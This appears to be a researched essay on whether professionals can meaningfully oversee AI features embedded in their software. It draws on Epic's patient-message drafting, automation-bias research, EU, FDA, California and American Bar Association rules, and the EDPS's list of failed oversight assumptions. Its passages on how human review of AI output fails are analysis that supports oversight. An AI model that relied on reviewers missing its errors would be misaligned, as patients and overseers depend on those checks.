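# Can end users meaningfully oversee AI features embedded in professional software?

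## What embedded AI features are, and what overseeing them would mean

An embedded AI feature is an AI function inside software that a professional already uses for other work. Patient record systems draft replies to patients, code editors propose the next lines of a program, legal research services summarise cases, and some police and social work systems turn recordings into written reports. The professional who receives the output is the end user. Organisations that adopt these features usually make the end user responsible for catching errors. They often call this having a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect. Most of the best evidence on whether this arrangement protects anyone comes from medicine, and there is much less on lawyers, programmers, social workers and police officers.

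### One message, from patient to reply

In the spring of 2024, the University Medical Center Groningen, a large Dutch academic hospital, ran a sixteen-week study of a feature that drafts replies to patients. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the route a message takes.

When a patient writes through the hospital's online portal, the message goes into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. Each category has its own prompt, a standing set of instructions to the language model GPT-4. The software adds the patient's message to the prompt, along with facts from the chart such as age, allergies, current medication and coming appointments, and GPT-4 drafts a reply. The draft is ready when the doctor opens the message in the record system's inbox, and the doctor can start from it or from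 a blank reply. The doctor cannot send the draft immediately and must review it before editing or sending it.

In one published example, a patient who had had norovirus was due to hand in a stool sample. The draft confirmed that the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks after the symptoms, and advised sending the sample after that. The doctor's reply recommended waiting four weeks, explained what would happen if the test value was high, and wished the patient well. It is hard to tell from outside whether the doctor caught a mistake or only preferred four weeks.

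Counts of edited words cannot show whether doctors meaningfully oversee AI drafts, and the Groningen study mostly reports such counts. Doctors started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, and in 43% of those cases they kept more than a tenth of its text. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues take the pattern of use and editing as a sign of safe use, but a doctor can rewrite the greeting and leave a wrong dose unchanged.

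### Who can see and change what

Three parties contributed to that reply. The vendor is the company that builds or sells the software (EU law says "provider"). Here it was Epic, an American maker of patient record systems, which chose the four categories and supplied the software that passes each message to the model and the model's draft to the inbox. The deployer is the organisation that uses the software, here the hospital. Its team worked with outside experts on the prompts, tried each version on at least twenty old messages per category, and went through three to six versions. Six physicians then tested the result for three months in a dummy environment, and the team then fixed the wording. The end users were the hundred doctors who answered the messages.

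Those doctors could see the patient's message and the draft, and could keep, change or discard any draft. They had no access to the prompts, which were the same for every specialty. A gynaecologist whose drafts kept missing the point could delete them one at a time but could not change the prompts that produced them. Outsiders could not examine the prompts either, because the hospital's agreement with Epic barred it from publishing them. Vendors can tell users something about a model in a model card, a short structured document on its purpose, data, performance and limits, but the card describes the model in general, not the particular draft a user is reviewing.

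The quality of the drafts that users review depends a good deal on choices the vendor and deployer make, and users cannot change it by reviewing more carefully. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to rate draft replies to the same 51 messages from cancer patients, without telling them which system had written each draft. On a five-point scale of quality, Epic's drafts averaged 2.95, while drafts from two systems that the institution managed itself averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected to spend less effort editing the drafts from those two systems. The sample is small and comes from one specialty, and the study did not measure editing time or harm to patients.

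### Why this is different from opening a chatbot

A lawyer who opens a chatbot chooses to ask, writes the question, and knows what she left out of it. With an embedded feature, someone else has usually made that choice and written the question, so she may not know what was left out. The AI's draft appears in the middle of a task she was already doing, often before she has formed her own view.

The Groningen doctors had at least accepted an invitation, and had completed a compulsory online course before any drafts appeared. Outside a study, the organisation tends to decide for its doctors which features to turn on. *Health systems begin activating Epic's new features*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes Penn State Health signing on for Epic's whole AI suite and weighing which tools to switch on from the first day and which to leave for later. *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features*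 (Diaz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Memorial Health, in Savannah, Georgia, held off on 50 of Epic's AI features in favour of a gradual introduction.

Such features are now common. In a 2024 survey of 2,174 American hospitals, 31.5% said they used generative AI inside their record system and another 24.7% planned to within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. In a 2026 survey, 36% of health systems had adopted AI-drafted replies, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*.

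Drafting features have also been introduced where clinicians have little time. HIT Consultant (2026) cites an analysis in which messages from patients rose 153% between 2020 and 2025. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians spent about 50 minutes a day on their inbox, more than a third of it outside working hours. Hospitals buy drafting features largely to reduce this work. Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, describes a tool "built directly into Epic" that drafts comments on test results for clinicians to review, edit and personalise. It has helped write more than 55,000 messages, and clinicians who start from its drafts save nine seconds per comment on average.

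Clinicians still don't have to use the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers live pilots in which uptake was low and clinicians had to edit nearly every draft before sending it. But being able to ignore a draft gives them less control than being able to decide whether drafts appear at all or what goes into them.

### What counts as oversight

"Oversight" can mean anything from a glance to a formal audit. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition from a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. The aim is to reduce the risks of using the system for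 a specific task to a sufficient degree.

In this definition, "deliberate" means that an organisation must assign the role to someone and train them for it; having a person nearby is not enough. Intervening requires both the understanding to recognise that something is wrong and the power to act on it. Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. A review step is therefore only nominal oversight if it does not measurably reduce errors or harm, even when a named person is responsible for it.

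Some forms of effective oversight are more demanding than others. The least demanding is handover, in which the human takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. For example, a doctor may see that a draft answers the wrong question and start again from a blank reply. Error detection is harder, because the draft may be fluent and plausible but wrong in one detail, which the doctor has to find. Synergy is harder still. The doctor must correct the bad drafts and leave the good ones unchanged, well enough that doctor and AI together do better than either would separately. Managers who hope for time savings as well as safety are counting on something close to synergy, since a doctor who rewrites every draft from scratch will save no time.

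Gaube and colleagues also separate the task layer from the oversight layer. The task layer contains the work, the AI system, the people who use it, and the rules and routines around them. The oversight layer contains the people who monitor that work and step in, with the tools and time their organisation gives them. Their example is an AI tool that flags possible bleeding in head scans. The radiologist or emergency doctor who reads the flagged scan and makes the diagnosis belongs to the task layer. A senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for a gradual decline in the tool's accuracy belong to the oversight layer.

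One person can both use a tool and oversee it. A radiologist who overrides a wrong flag while reading a scan is doing both at once. With embedded features, this is normal. The doctor at the inbox has to answer the patient and also check the software that is helping her answer. She oversees it in real time, looking at one output. Gaube and colleagues hold that there should also be at least two other kinds of overseer: people who follow the system's behaviour across many cases and can have it retrained or redesigned, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties.

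The two jobs compete for the same time. In the Groningen logs, doctors who kept a substantial part of the draft spent a median of 53 seconds between last viewing the message and beginning to reply, against 34 seconds for those who started blank. They then spent less time writing, 74 seconds against 88. The totals were 153 and 157 seconds, a difference well within chance. Reading the draft took roughly as much time as the doctors saved in typing. If an employer wants to save more time, some of it will probably have to come from the reading, which is when doctors oversee the draft. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance.

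### Automation bias and justified reliance

The best-known failure of this kind of checking is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output, or to miss what it omits, despite available evidence that the output is wrong or incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces this bias through aviation and monitoring tasks to AI-assisted medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

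It takes two forms. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when a doctor sends a draft telling a patient to take a tablet twice a day although the medication list on the same screen says once. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not raise it. For example, a patient asks for a repeat prescription and mentions chest pain in the last line, but the draft deals only with the prescription and the doctor overlooks the chest pain too. Omissions are arguably worse in drafted text, because the draft may contain no wrong sentence for the doctor to notice.

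Bengio and colleagues say people do this because they overlook warning signs, believe the machine's judgement is better than their own and, above all, prefer mental shortcuts. They describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Some designers try to counter the shortcuts with cognitive forcing, which makes users commit to their own judgement, or slow down, before they accept an AI output.

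However, following a machine is not in itself a bias. A doctor who sends a good draft unchanged has acted sensibly. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) locates the fault in deferring even when one's independent judgement would have reached a different and correct conclusion. The words "available evidence" in the definition also narrow what counts as automation bias. If the laboratory mixed up two samples and nothing in the record hints at it, a doctor who passes on the AI's reading of the result has been unlucky rather than biased. If the doctor passes on a wrong dose from the AI when the right one was on the screen, automation bias may well be involved.

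Users can also rely on a feature too little. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) takes up an older distinction between misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, and disuse, which is relying on it too little. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) states that false alarms often cause disuse, and that trust should match how reliable the aid actually is. A single decision therefore seldom reveals which failure, if any, is occurring. A doctor who accepts nineteen drafts out of twenty may be careless, or may be using a feature that is right that often.

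### Two tests and a formula

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested physicians with a deliberately failing AI. Their paper, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, proposes two criteria for successful oversight. Either the professional with the AI does better than the AI alone, or the professional with the AI does no worse than the unassisted baseline, which is how well the same professional does the task without the AI.

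A little arithmetic makes these criteria easier to apply. Let p be the share of AI outputs that are wrong. Let c be the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the user corrects before they take effect. Users also do damage now and then, so let w be the share of correct outputs that they spoil. The errors left after review are the wrong outputs that slipped through plus the right ones that the user spoiled:

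remaining error = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)w

Suppose a feature is wrong 10% of the time, and its user catches a third of the errors and spoils 2% of the correct outputs. Out of 1,000 drafts, 100 are wrong. The user fixes about 33 of them and misses the other 67. The user also spoils 18 of the 900 correct drafts. That leaves 85 bad replies, or about 8.5%. These numbers are made up for illustration. The formula also assumes that a user who changes a wrong output always makes it right, and it counts all errors equally, although a wrong dose is more serious than a misspelt name.

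With an error rate of 8.5%, the user does better than the AI alone, but by less than one might expect from a catch rate of one third, because the 18 spoiled drafts cancel more than half of the 33 repairs. Review improves on the AI only when repairs outnumber spoiled drafts (pc > (1 − p)w). In this example, the two are equal when the user spoils about 3.7% of the correct drafts.

If the feature improves until it is wrong only 2% of the time and the user's habits stay the same, the error rate after the user's review is about 3.3%. The user now makes the results worse because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to spoil. Schlicker and colleagues saw something like this in their experiment, where physicians with the AI did worse than the AI alone when it was most reliable.

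To compare the user's error rate with the unassisted baseline, we also need h, the error rate of the same professionals working without the AI. If h is 12%, the 8.5% in the first example is an improvement. If h is 5%, the patients would have been better off without the feature, even though the doctor's review removed errors from its output.

If a user approves every draft, c and w are both zero and the remaining error is p. If a user ignores every draft and does the work alone, the remaining error is h. Schlicker and colleagues' criteria compare a real user with these two extremes. Synergy, as Gaube and colleagues use the term, means a lower remaining error than either. Automation bias appears in the formula as a low c, and distrust of a good feature can appear as a high w if users replace sound output with something worse.

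Edit counts like Groningen's do not measure any of these quantities. To estimate c, someone has to know which outputs were originally wrong. Experts can judge a sample of outputs afresh, or an organisation can plant known mistakes (seeded errors) among the outputs and count how many its reviewers correct.

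## The case for relying on the professional who uses the software

Many vendors, regulators and professional bodies hold that the professional at the screen is the right person to catch an AI feature's errors. Several laws already build on that view. The argument for it has four premises:

1. The professional knows the case and has information that the software lacks.
2. She has trained for this kind of work and holds a licence to judge it.
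3. She already answers for the work of juniors and the readings of instruments.
4. She is the last person who can stop an error before it does harm.

If all four are true, the professional can recognise a bad output, has a duty to look for one, and is present when looking can still help. It is hard to name anyone else in that position. A vendor may know from testing that 3% of its drafts contain a mistake, but not whether the draft on a particular doctor's screen is one of them.

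To improve on the AI alone, the professional doesn't have to catch every error; she only has to fix more outputs than she spoils. The user in the earlier example spoils 2% of the correct outputs, so she must catch more than 18% of the errors if the feature is wrong 10% of the time, and more than 98% if it is wrong 2% of the time. But someone who knows her field should seldom spoil a correct output. If she spoils only one in 500, catching about 10% of the errors is enough even when the feature is wrong only 2% of the time. The argument therefore depends at least as much on professionals leaving correct outputs alone as on their noticing errors.

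### What would have to be true

Suppose a doctor told a patient by phone yesterday to stop taking a medication and has not yet updated the chart. If the software drafts a message telling the patient to keep taking it, the draft agrees with everything the software can read, and only the doctor can see that it is wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance on programs that advise clinicians, relies on the same idea when it describes clinicians weighing a recommendation together with other information and factors they know about.

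This premise holds only if the reviewer knows the fact that would reveal the error and thinks of it while reading. A doctor covering a colleague's inbox may never have met the patient. A lawyer who wants a summary of 200 contracts usually has not read them, so the software has processed more of the case than she has. Users can probably contribute least when checking the features that save them the most reading.

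The premise that training equips professionals to catch the software's mistakes is easier to defend. A pharmacist who knows that patients with arthritis take methotrexate once a week can see that a daily dose is wrong without knowing how language models work. But a licence shows that its holder once met a standard for doing the work herself. The premise holds only if being able to do the work well also enables her to spot mistakes in a draft, the mistakes fall within her field, and she keeps that ability after years of working from drafts.

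Professionals have long relied on juniors and instruments. Partners in law firms sign documents that associates drafted, and doctors act on laboratory values that they could not reproduce. But a partner learns which associate is careless and can ask him why he cited a case, and a laboratory calibrates its analysers and knows their margin of error. An AI feature is comparable only if the professional has similar grounds for deciding how closely to check it, such as a measured error rate or a recognisable pattern of mistakes.

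Whether the professional is the last person to check the software's output depends on the task. A pharmacist checks a prescription after the doctor signs it, and opposing counsel will look up the cases in a brief. But a doctor's reply to a patient goes straight to the patient, who usually cannot tell a wrong dose from a right one. Being last gives the professional a stronger duty to look for errors, but it does not make her better at finding them. The case for relying on her also assumes that the mistake is visible when she reviews the output and that she has the time and authority to stop it.

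One person has to meet all of these conditions at the same time. The patient's own doctor knows the case but may be tired and working through her inbox at ten at night, while a rested colleague with the same licence doesn't know the patient. Even then, the premises only establish that a professional could catch the error, and experiments are needed to find out how often professionals do.

### The EU AI Act

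The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, applies its oversight duties to systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their use in areas such as recruitment, policing and access to public benefits (Annex III). Others are high-risk because they are products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, or are safety components of those products.

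Many embedded features fall outside both groups. Annex III does not list a programmer's code editor or a law firm's research assistant. The July 2026 amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) add that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency or convenience is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Lawyers could disagree about whether that exception covers a feature that drafts replies to patients.

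For the systems it does cover, the Act divides the work between vendor and deployer. Article 14 requires vendors to design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists what those people should be able to do: understand what the system can and cannot do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, decide when not to use the system, override it, and interrupt it, for example with a stop button.

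The reviewer's job is to deal with risks that remain after the vendor has met the Act's other requirements, including those on risk management, data, documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity. This is a comparatively cautious use of the argument from professional competence, because the reviewer is an additional layer of protection and the vendor cannot use her presence as a reason to skip the other requirements.

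Article 26, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, requires deployers to use the system according to the vendor's instructions and to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A hospital that names an overseer but gives her no power to reject an output would break the oversight requirement. One that gives her forty seconds per case might break it too, but the article sets no figure for time or workload and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

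The passage on automation bias requires only that vendors enable overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. A vendor could plausibly satisfy this with a warning in the instructions. But a doctor who knows about automation bias can still send the wrong dose, and neither article requires anyone to check whether reviewers who have read the warning catch more errors than those who have not.

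The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where legislators evidently did not think one trained reviewer was enough. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm it. The clause, which the German data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers the requirement disproportionate. If each reviewer catches half of the false matches and their misses are unrelated, a quarter get through instead of half. In practice, two people looking at the same convincing resemblance will often make the same mistake, so the gain is probably smaller.

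Articles 14 and 26 do not bind anyone yet. The July amendments left their wording unchanged but postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, confirms both new dates.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament. A vendor that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. No such standard exists yet for human oversight, so there is no agreed way to show that people can oversee a system effectively.

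The amendments also affect who will ever come under these duties. A high-risk system already on the market when its compliance date arrives will be subject to the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private clinic could therefore spend years using a feature released in 2027 without Article 14 applying to it.

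The duty on training is also weaker. Article 4, which already applies and covers AI systems of every risk level, used to require vendors and deployers to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. Since July they need only take measures to support that literacy, and under the new text they do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The European Union justifies the change by citing the burden on small companies. For an embedded feature that is not high-risk, this is the Act's main provision on whether users know how to judge the feature.

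### The independent-review test for clinical software

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, so its maker does not need the FDA's clearance before selling it. The software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heartbeat trace. It must work with medical information, such as a diagnosis or a laboratory result. It must support rather than replace a health professional's decision. And it must be intended to let that professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

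The FDA counts software that makes recommendations to patients as a medical device, but it may not count software that gives the same advice to their doctor. Part of the reason for not having the regulator examine the doctor's software is that the doctor can review its recommendations. The EU, by contrast, requires human oversight in addition to the vendor's other duties.

The guidance recommends that clinicians receive several kinds of information in return. The software or its labelling should state the intended users and patients, the input data, and how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the kinds of patients they studied and the results. The output should also state what is known and unknown about the individual patient, including any missing data. All of this should be in plain language, with the facts most relevant to the decision first.

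Two of the FDA's invented examples show how the test works. A program that suggests treatments for end-stage kidney disease passes because it names the clinical guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's details match their criteria, and flags anything missing from the record. Another program, which suggests what to do after a mammogram, fails because the clinician cannot tell which information from the record it used, whether the developers tested it on separate data, or which variables drove the recommendation. Its training set of 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites does not help her judge the patient's case.

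The FDA also gives automation bias more weight than it receives in the wording of Article 14. It reasons that the bias gets worse under time pressure. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the test, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. For this reason, the FDA still regulates an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device.

That rule includes one of the argument's conditions, but it applies to the urgency of the decision, not the pace of the working day. A choice between cholesterol drugs can wait until tomorrow, but a doctor may still make it in half a minute between patients. In the kidney example, the guidance simply states that the clinician is expected to have "sufficient time and training".

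The test also requires little proof. Under the nonbinding guidance, developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases, but the test otherwise depends on the software's purpose and what it discloses. The guidance does not make the exemption depend on how many clinicians open the explanation, or on whether those who open it reject more of the bad recommendations.

The test has also become easier to pass. *FDA loosens the reins* (McDermott Will & Schulte, 2026) describes the January 2026 revision as part of a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without prior review. For instance, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software may name one antibiotic, or turn a radiologist's findings into a summary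 with a specific diagnosis, which a clinician should then review, revise and finalise. A clinician given one answer can accept it without making the comparison that a list of options requires, so more depends on her forming her own view.

### California's AB 3030

California's AB 3030 took effect on 1 January 2025, as BCLP's *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare* notes. It covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to communicate clinical information to patients. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank, each message must carry a disclaimer saying that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" it.

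An earlier draft of the bill, which the California Assembly analysed in committee, required a disclaimer even on reviewed messages, though the disclaimer could mention the review. The Medical Board of California (2024) lists the full exemption among later amendments. The change makes sense if one accepts the four premises. Once a doctor has checked a message and made it her own, the patient has no more need to know that AI drafted it than to know that a secretary did. The exemption also gives hospitals a reason to have clinicians read the drafts instead of adding a disclaimer and sending them automatically.

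But the statute requires very little of the reviewer. Its text, which the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces, defines terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "health care provider" but not "read and reviewed". It sets no minimum time and requires no record of the review. A doctor's review has the same legal effect whether the doctor skims the draft or checks each dose against the chart. The reviewer must be licensed but doesn't have to be the patient's own doctor, and so may not know the case.

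Under the exemption, the patient isn't told that AI wrote the first draft. A patient who knew might question an odd sentence that she would otherwise accept on her doctor's authority. Removing the notice takes away this small extra check, so the doctor is more likely to be the last person who can stop an error.

Physicians who break the law are subject to the jurisdiction of the Medical Board of California or its osteopathic counterpart, which gives the duty some force. However, to show that a doctor had not reviewed a message, an investigator would need evidence of what she did at the screen. Hospital software can log how long a message stayed open, as it did in Groningen, but this doesn't show whether the doctor was reading carefully or had paused.

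### Formal Opinion 512 and the lawyer's duty to verify

In July 2024, the American Bar Association, the largest association of US lawyers, addressed this question in Formal Opinion 512, which applies the association's model rules of conduct to generative AI. The opinion is advisory because each state sets and enforces its own rules, but it is the profession's most prominent statement on the subject.

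Under the opinion, a lawyer who relies on AI output without an appropriate degree of independent verification may breach her duty of competence. How much verification is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. The requirements are most specific for court filings, where she must review the output, including the citations, correct any misstatements of law or fact, and add any controlling authority it left out. The opinion also draws on the rules for supervising other people's work, which makes the comparison with juniors part of its legal reasoning. It calls on managing lawyers to set policies on AI and see that their staff are trained.

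Under the opinion, a lawyer may need to verify a tool's output less if her experience with the tool gives her a reasonable basis for relying on it. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts does not necessarily have to read them all if she has already read a smaller set herself, compared them with the summaries and found the summaries accurate.

This is the closest any of the four sets of rules comes to calling for a measurement, and it is a sensible approach when the lawyer has read less of the material than the software has processed. But it measures the tool's error rate, not her ability to catch its errors. Even if she checks 30 randomly chosen summaries and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as 9.5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). To rule out an error rate above 1% with the same confidence, she would need to check about 300 summaries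 and find no mistakes, by which point much of the saving may be gone.

An article in the National Law Review objects to the whole allowance. Vendors update models and redesign interfaces, so a lawyer's experience with a tool last week may not predict how reliable it is today. The article argues that the opinion is inconsistent because it calls these tools "a rapidly moving target" but treats past experience as a reason to review less. This is a good objection to relying on general familiarity, but a weaker one to the sampling test, because a lawyer can repeat the test after each update if she learns of it.

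A defender of these rules could reply that professions have seldom demanded the proof missing here, that reviewers catch errors. Law firms do not usually test a partner with planted errors before letting her sign an associate's draft. They trust her training and expect discipline and lawsuits to deal with careless partners. Critics answer that this mostly settles whom to blame. The defense is most convincing in work where mistakes come to light. A false citation in a brief usually does, because the other side looks it up. But when a patient gets slightly wrong advice, the patient and the doctor who approved it may never find out.

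## The case that user oversight is mostly nominal

Sceptics accept that professionals are skilled and conscientious, but argue that checking software is a different job from the one they trained for, and that organisations give them little help with it. They often make three claims together: that users fail to catch errors, that the duty to review displaces better safeguards, and that this duty puts blame on the wrong people. Each can be true when the other two are false, so evidence for one does not establish the others.

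### Users fail to catch errors

The classic version of this claim is about industrial plants and cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered systems where a computer runs the process while a human operator watches and takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, but then leave operators the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, which are the hard parts of the job.

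Operators get worse at those hard parts because skills fade without use. After a long period of only watching, an experienced operator who once moved a process smoothly to a new level may make it swing back and forth around the target, as a beginner does. Knowledge also fades, and operators who have only ever watched may never acquire it. Bainbridge reports a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

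The operator also loses track of what the process is doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but nobody gets that time in an emergency. Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

Watching an automated system is difficult too. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, even an attentive operator has no good way to tell which decisions to reject, a job Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

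Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get so little practice. If she is right, the user's catch rate would probably fall as the feature improved. The earlier arithmetic was based on a constant catch rate, so it looks optimistic.

Her argument only partly fits embedded features. A doctor answering messages handles every draft rather than watching a dial, so the half-hour limit applies less directly. Hospitals also buy drafting features mainly to save time, not because the model knows the patient better than the doctor. The "impossible task" is therefore a bigger problem for risk scores and image readers than for drafted replies. Her point about practice applies more directly, since a doctor who seldom writes a reply from scratch gets less practice in deciding what it should contain.

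In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human direction. They argue that extended use of AI weakens the critical thinking, alertness and expertise that overseers need. Agents keep asking the user to approve their next step, and after enough requests she may stop paying attention to what she approves.

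Mitchell and colleagues think that developers, deployers and users should share the work of oversight, but that nearly all of it falls on users. Companies and policymakers tell users to audit, review and double-check, but give them almost none of the tools they need to do it well. The Groningen doctors were in a milder version of this position, since they could delete a draft but could not see the prompts behind it.

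One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines and autocomplete. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that she has to authorise partway through a long plan. This is a good reply for agents, but drafting features are closer to search engines, because a doctor can read a whole drafted letter before anything happens. The argument applies more strongly to a feature that could order tests or update a record by itself. Some of the evidence for lost attention also comes from users' own accounts, which cannot show how many errors they missed.

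*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidance papers and other documents on governments' use of algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction agencies can avoid by having someone rubber-stamp the output. Another 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight. None of the seven defines "meaningful", but together they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information.

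Green argues that people either cannot meet these conditions or do no better when they meet them. American judges, for example, are free to disagree with the risk scores they receive. They often do so to detain defendants whom the tool would release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. These judges may have a high w, as defined earlier, meaning that they make sound outputs worse instead of correcting bad ones. Police in London made the opposite mistake with live face recognition. They judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

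Many of Green's examples involve predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A doctor can often check a drafted dose against the medication list, so Green's evidence probably makes the doctor's task look harder than it is.

The best evidence against the claim that users fail at oversight comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, in the United States. A tool scored calls for risk from 1 to 20, and workers decided which ones to investigate. For some high scores, they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. After the tool launched in 2016, a fault made some database queries return zero incorrectly, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Workers were less likely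 to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

This is what advocates of relying on professionals would expect. The workers had heard the call and could look at the family's records, so they did not depend on the score. But many of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and the researchers used the recalculated score as their standard, not what later happened to the child. The study shows that professionals can resist a tool's errors in ordinary work, but not that they catch most of them.

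Even if users miss most errors, the other two claims don't follow. A hospital whose doctors skim their drafts might still test the feature thoroughly and take responsibility for its mistakes. The skimming also doesn't show that the hospital should drop the feature. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it puzzling that lawmakers want to require a human in the loop despite significant evidence that automation works in fields such as health care and transport. If reviewers add nothing to a good system, an organisation could remove them and keep the system. Green rejects that conclusion, and wants agencies to show that an algorithm and its human reviewers work well together before they use the algorithm.

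### Twelve optimistic assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) sets out twelve assumptions that people make about human oversight and gives an example of each one failing. Two concern the technology, seven concern how people and technology interact, and three concern how people behave.

| Assumption | Example from the EDPS |
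|---|---|
| The system will run only in the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed serious conditions such as heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists read mammograms less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong |
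| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a tool's predictions of reoffending |
| The overseer has the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power over the algorithm that set British exam grades in 2020 |
| A person and a machine together work better | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic control in emergencies |
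| The overseer has workable ways to override the system | Managers at some Polish job centres discouraged or banned overrides |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong advice came with a simple explanation |
| Oversight can make up for a system's defects | Many oncologists lacked the time or tools to challenge IBM Watson's treatment advice |
| The overseer knows what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked the training to interpret a violence risk score |
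| The overseer is able to do it | The safety driver of a self-driving Uber was watching a show when the car killed a pedestrian |
| The overseer means to protect the people affected | Australian welfare staff under volume targets issued debt notices without proper review |

These examples show that each assumption can fail, but not how often. Some aren't about end users. Babylon's symptom checker gave advice directly to patients, and the British advisory group was not reviewing individual grades.

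The Polish case is closer to that of a professional using an embedded feature. Between 2014 and 2019, software sorted job seekers into three groups that received different amounts of help, and advisers could formally change the result. But they had too many clients, little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some of their managers also feared that overrides would bring scrutiny from higher authorities. Checking only whether the software allowed overrides would not have revealed these obstacles.

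Management did much to make the review ineffective in both Poland and Australia, so better management might have made it work. The EDPS draws a similar conclusion and recommends giving reviewers enough time, showing them examples of the system's failures in training, and auditing how much they rely on the system. It also says organisations should combine human oversight with other safeguards.

### The duty displaces better safeguards

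A different complaint is that a company may test its product less thoroughly because it expects users to catch what the tests miss. According to the EDPS, for example, IBM relied on oncologists to catch unsafe recommendations from its cancer software.

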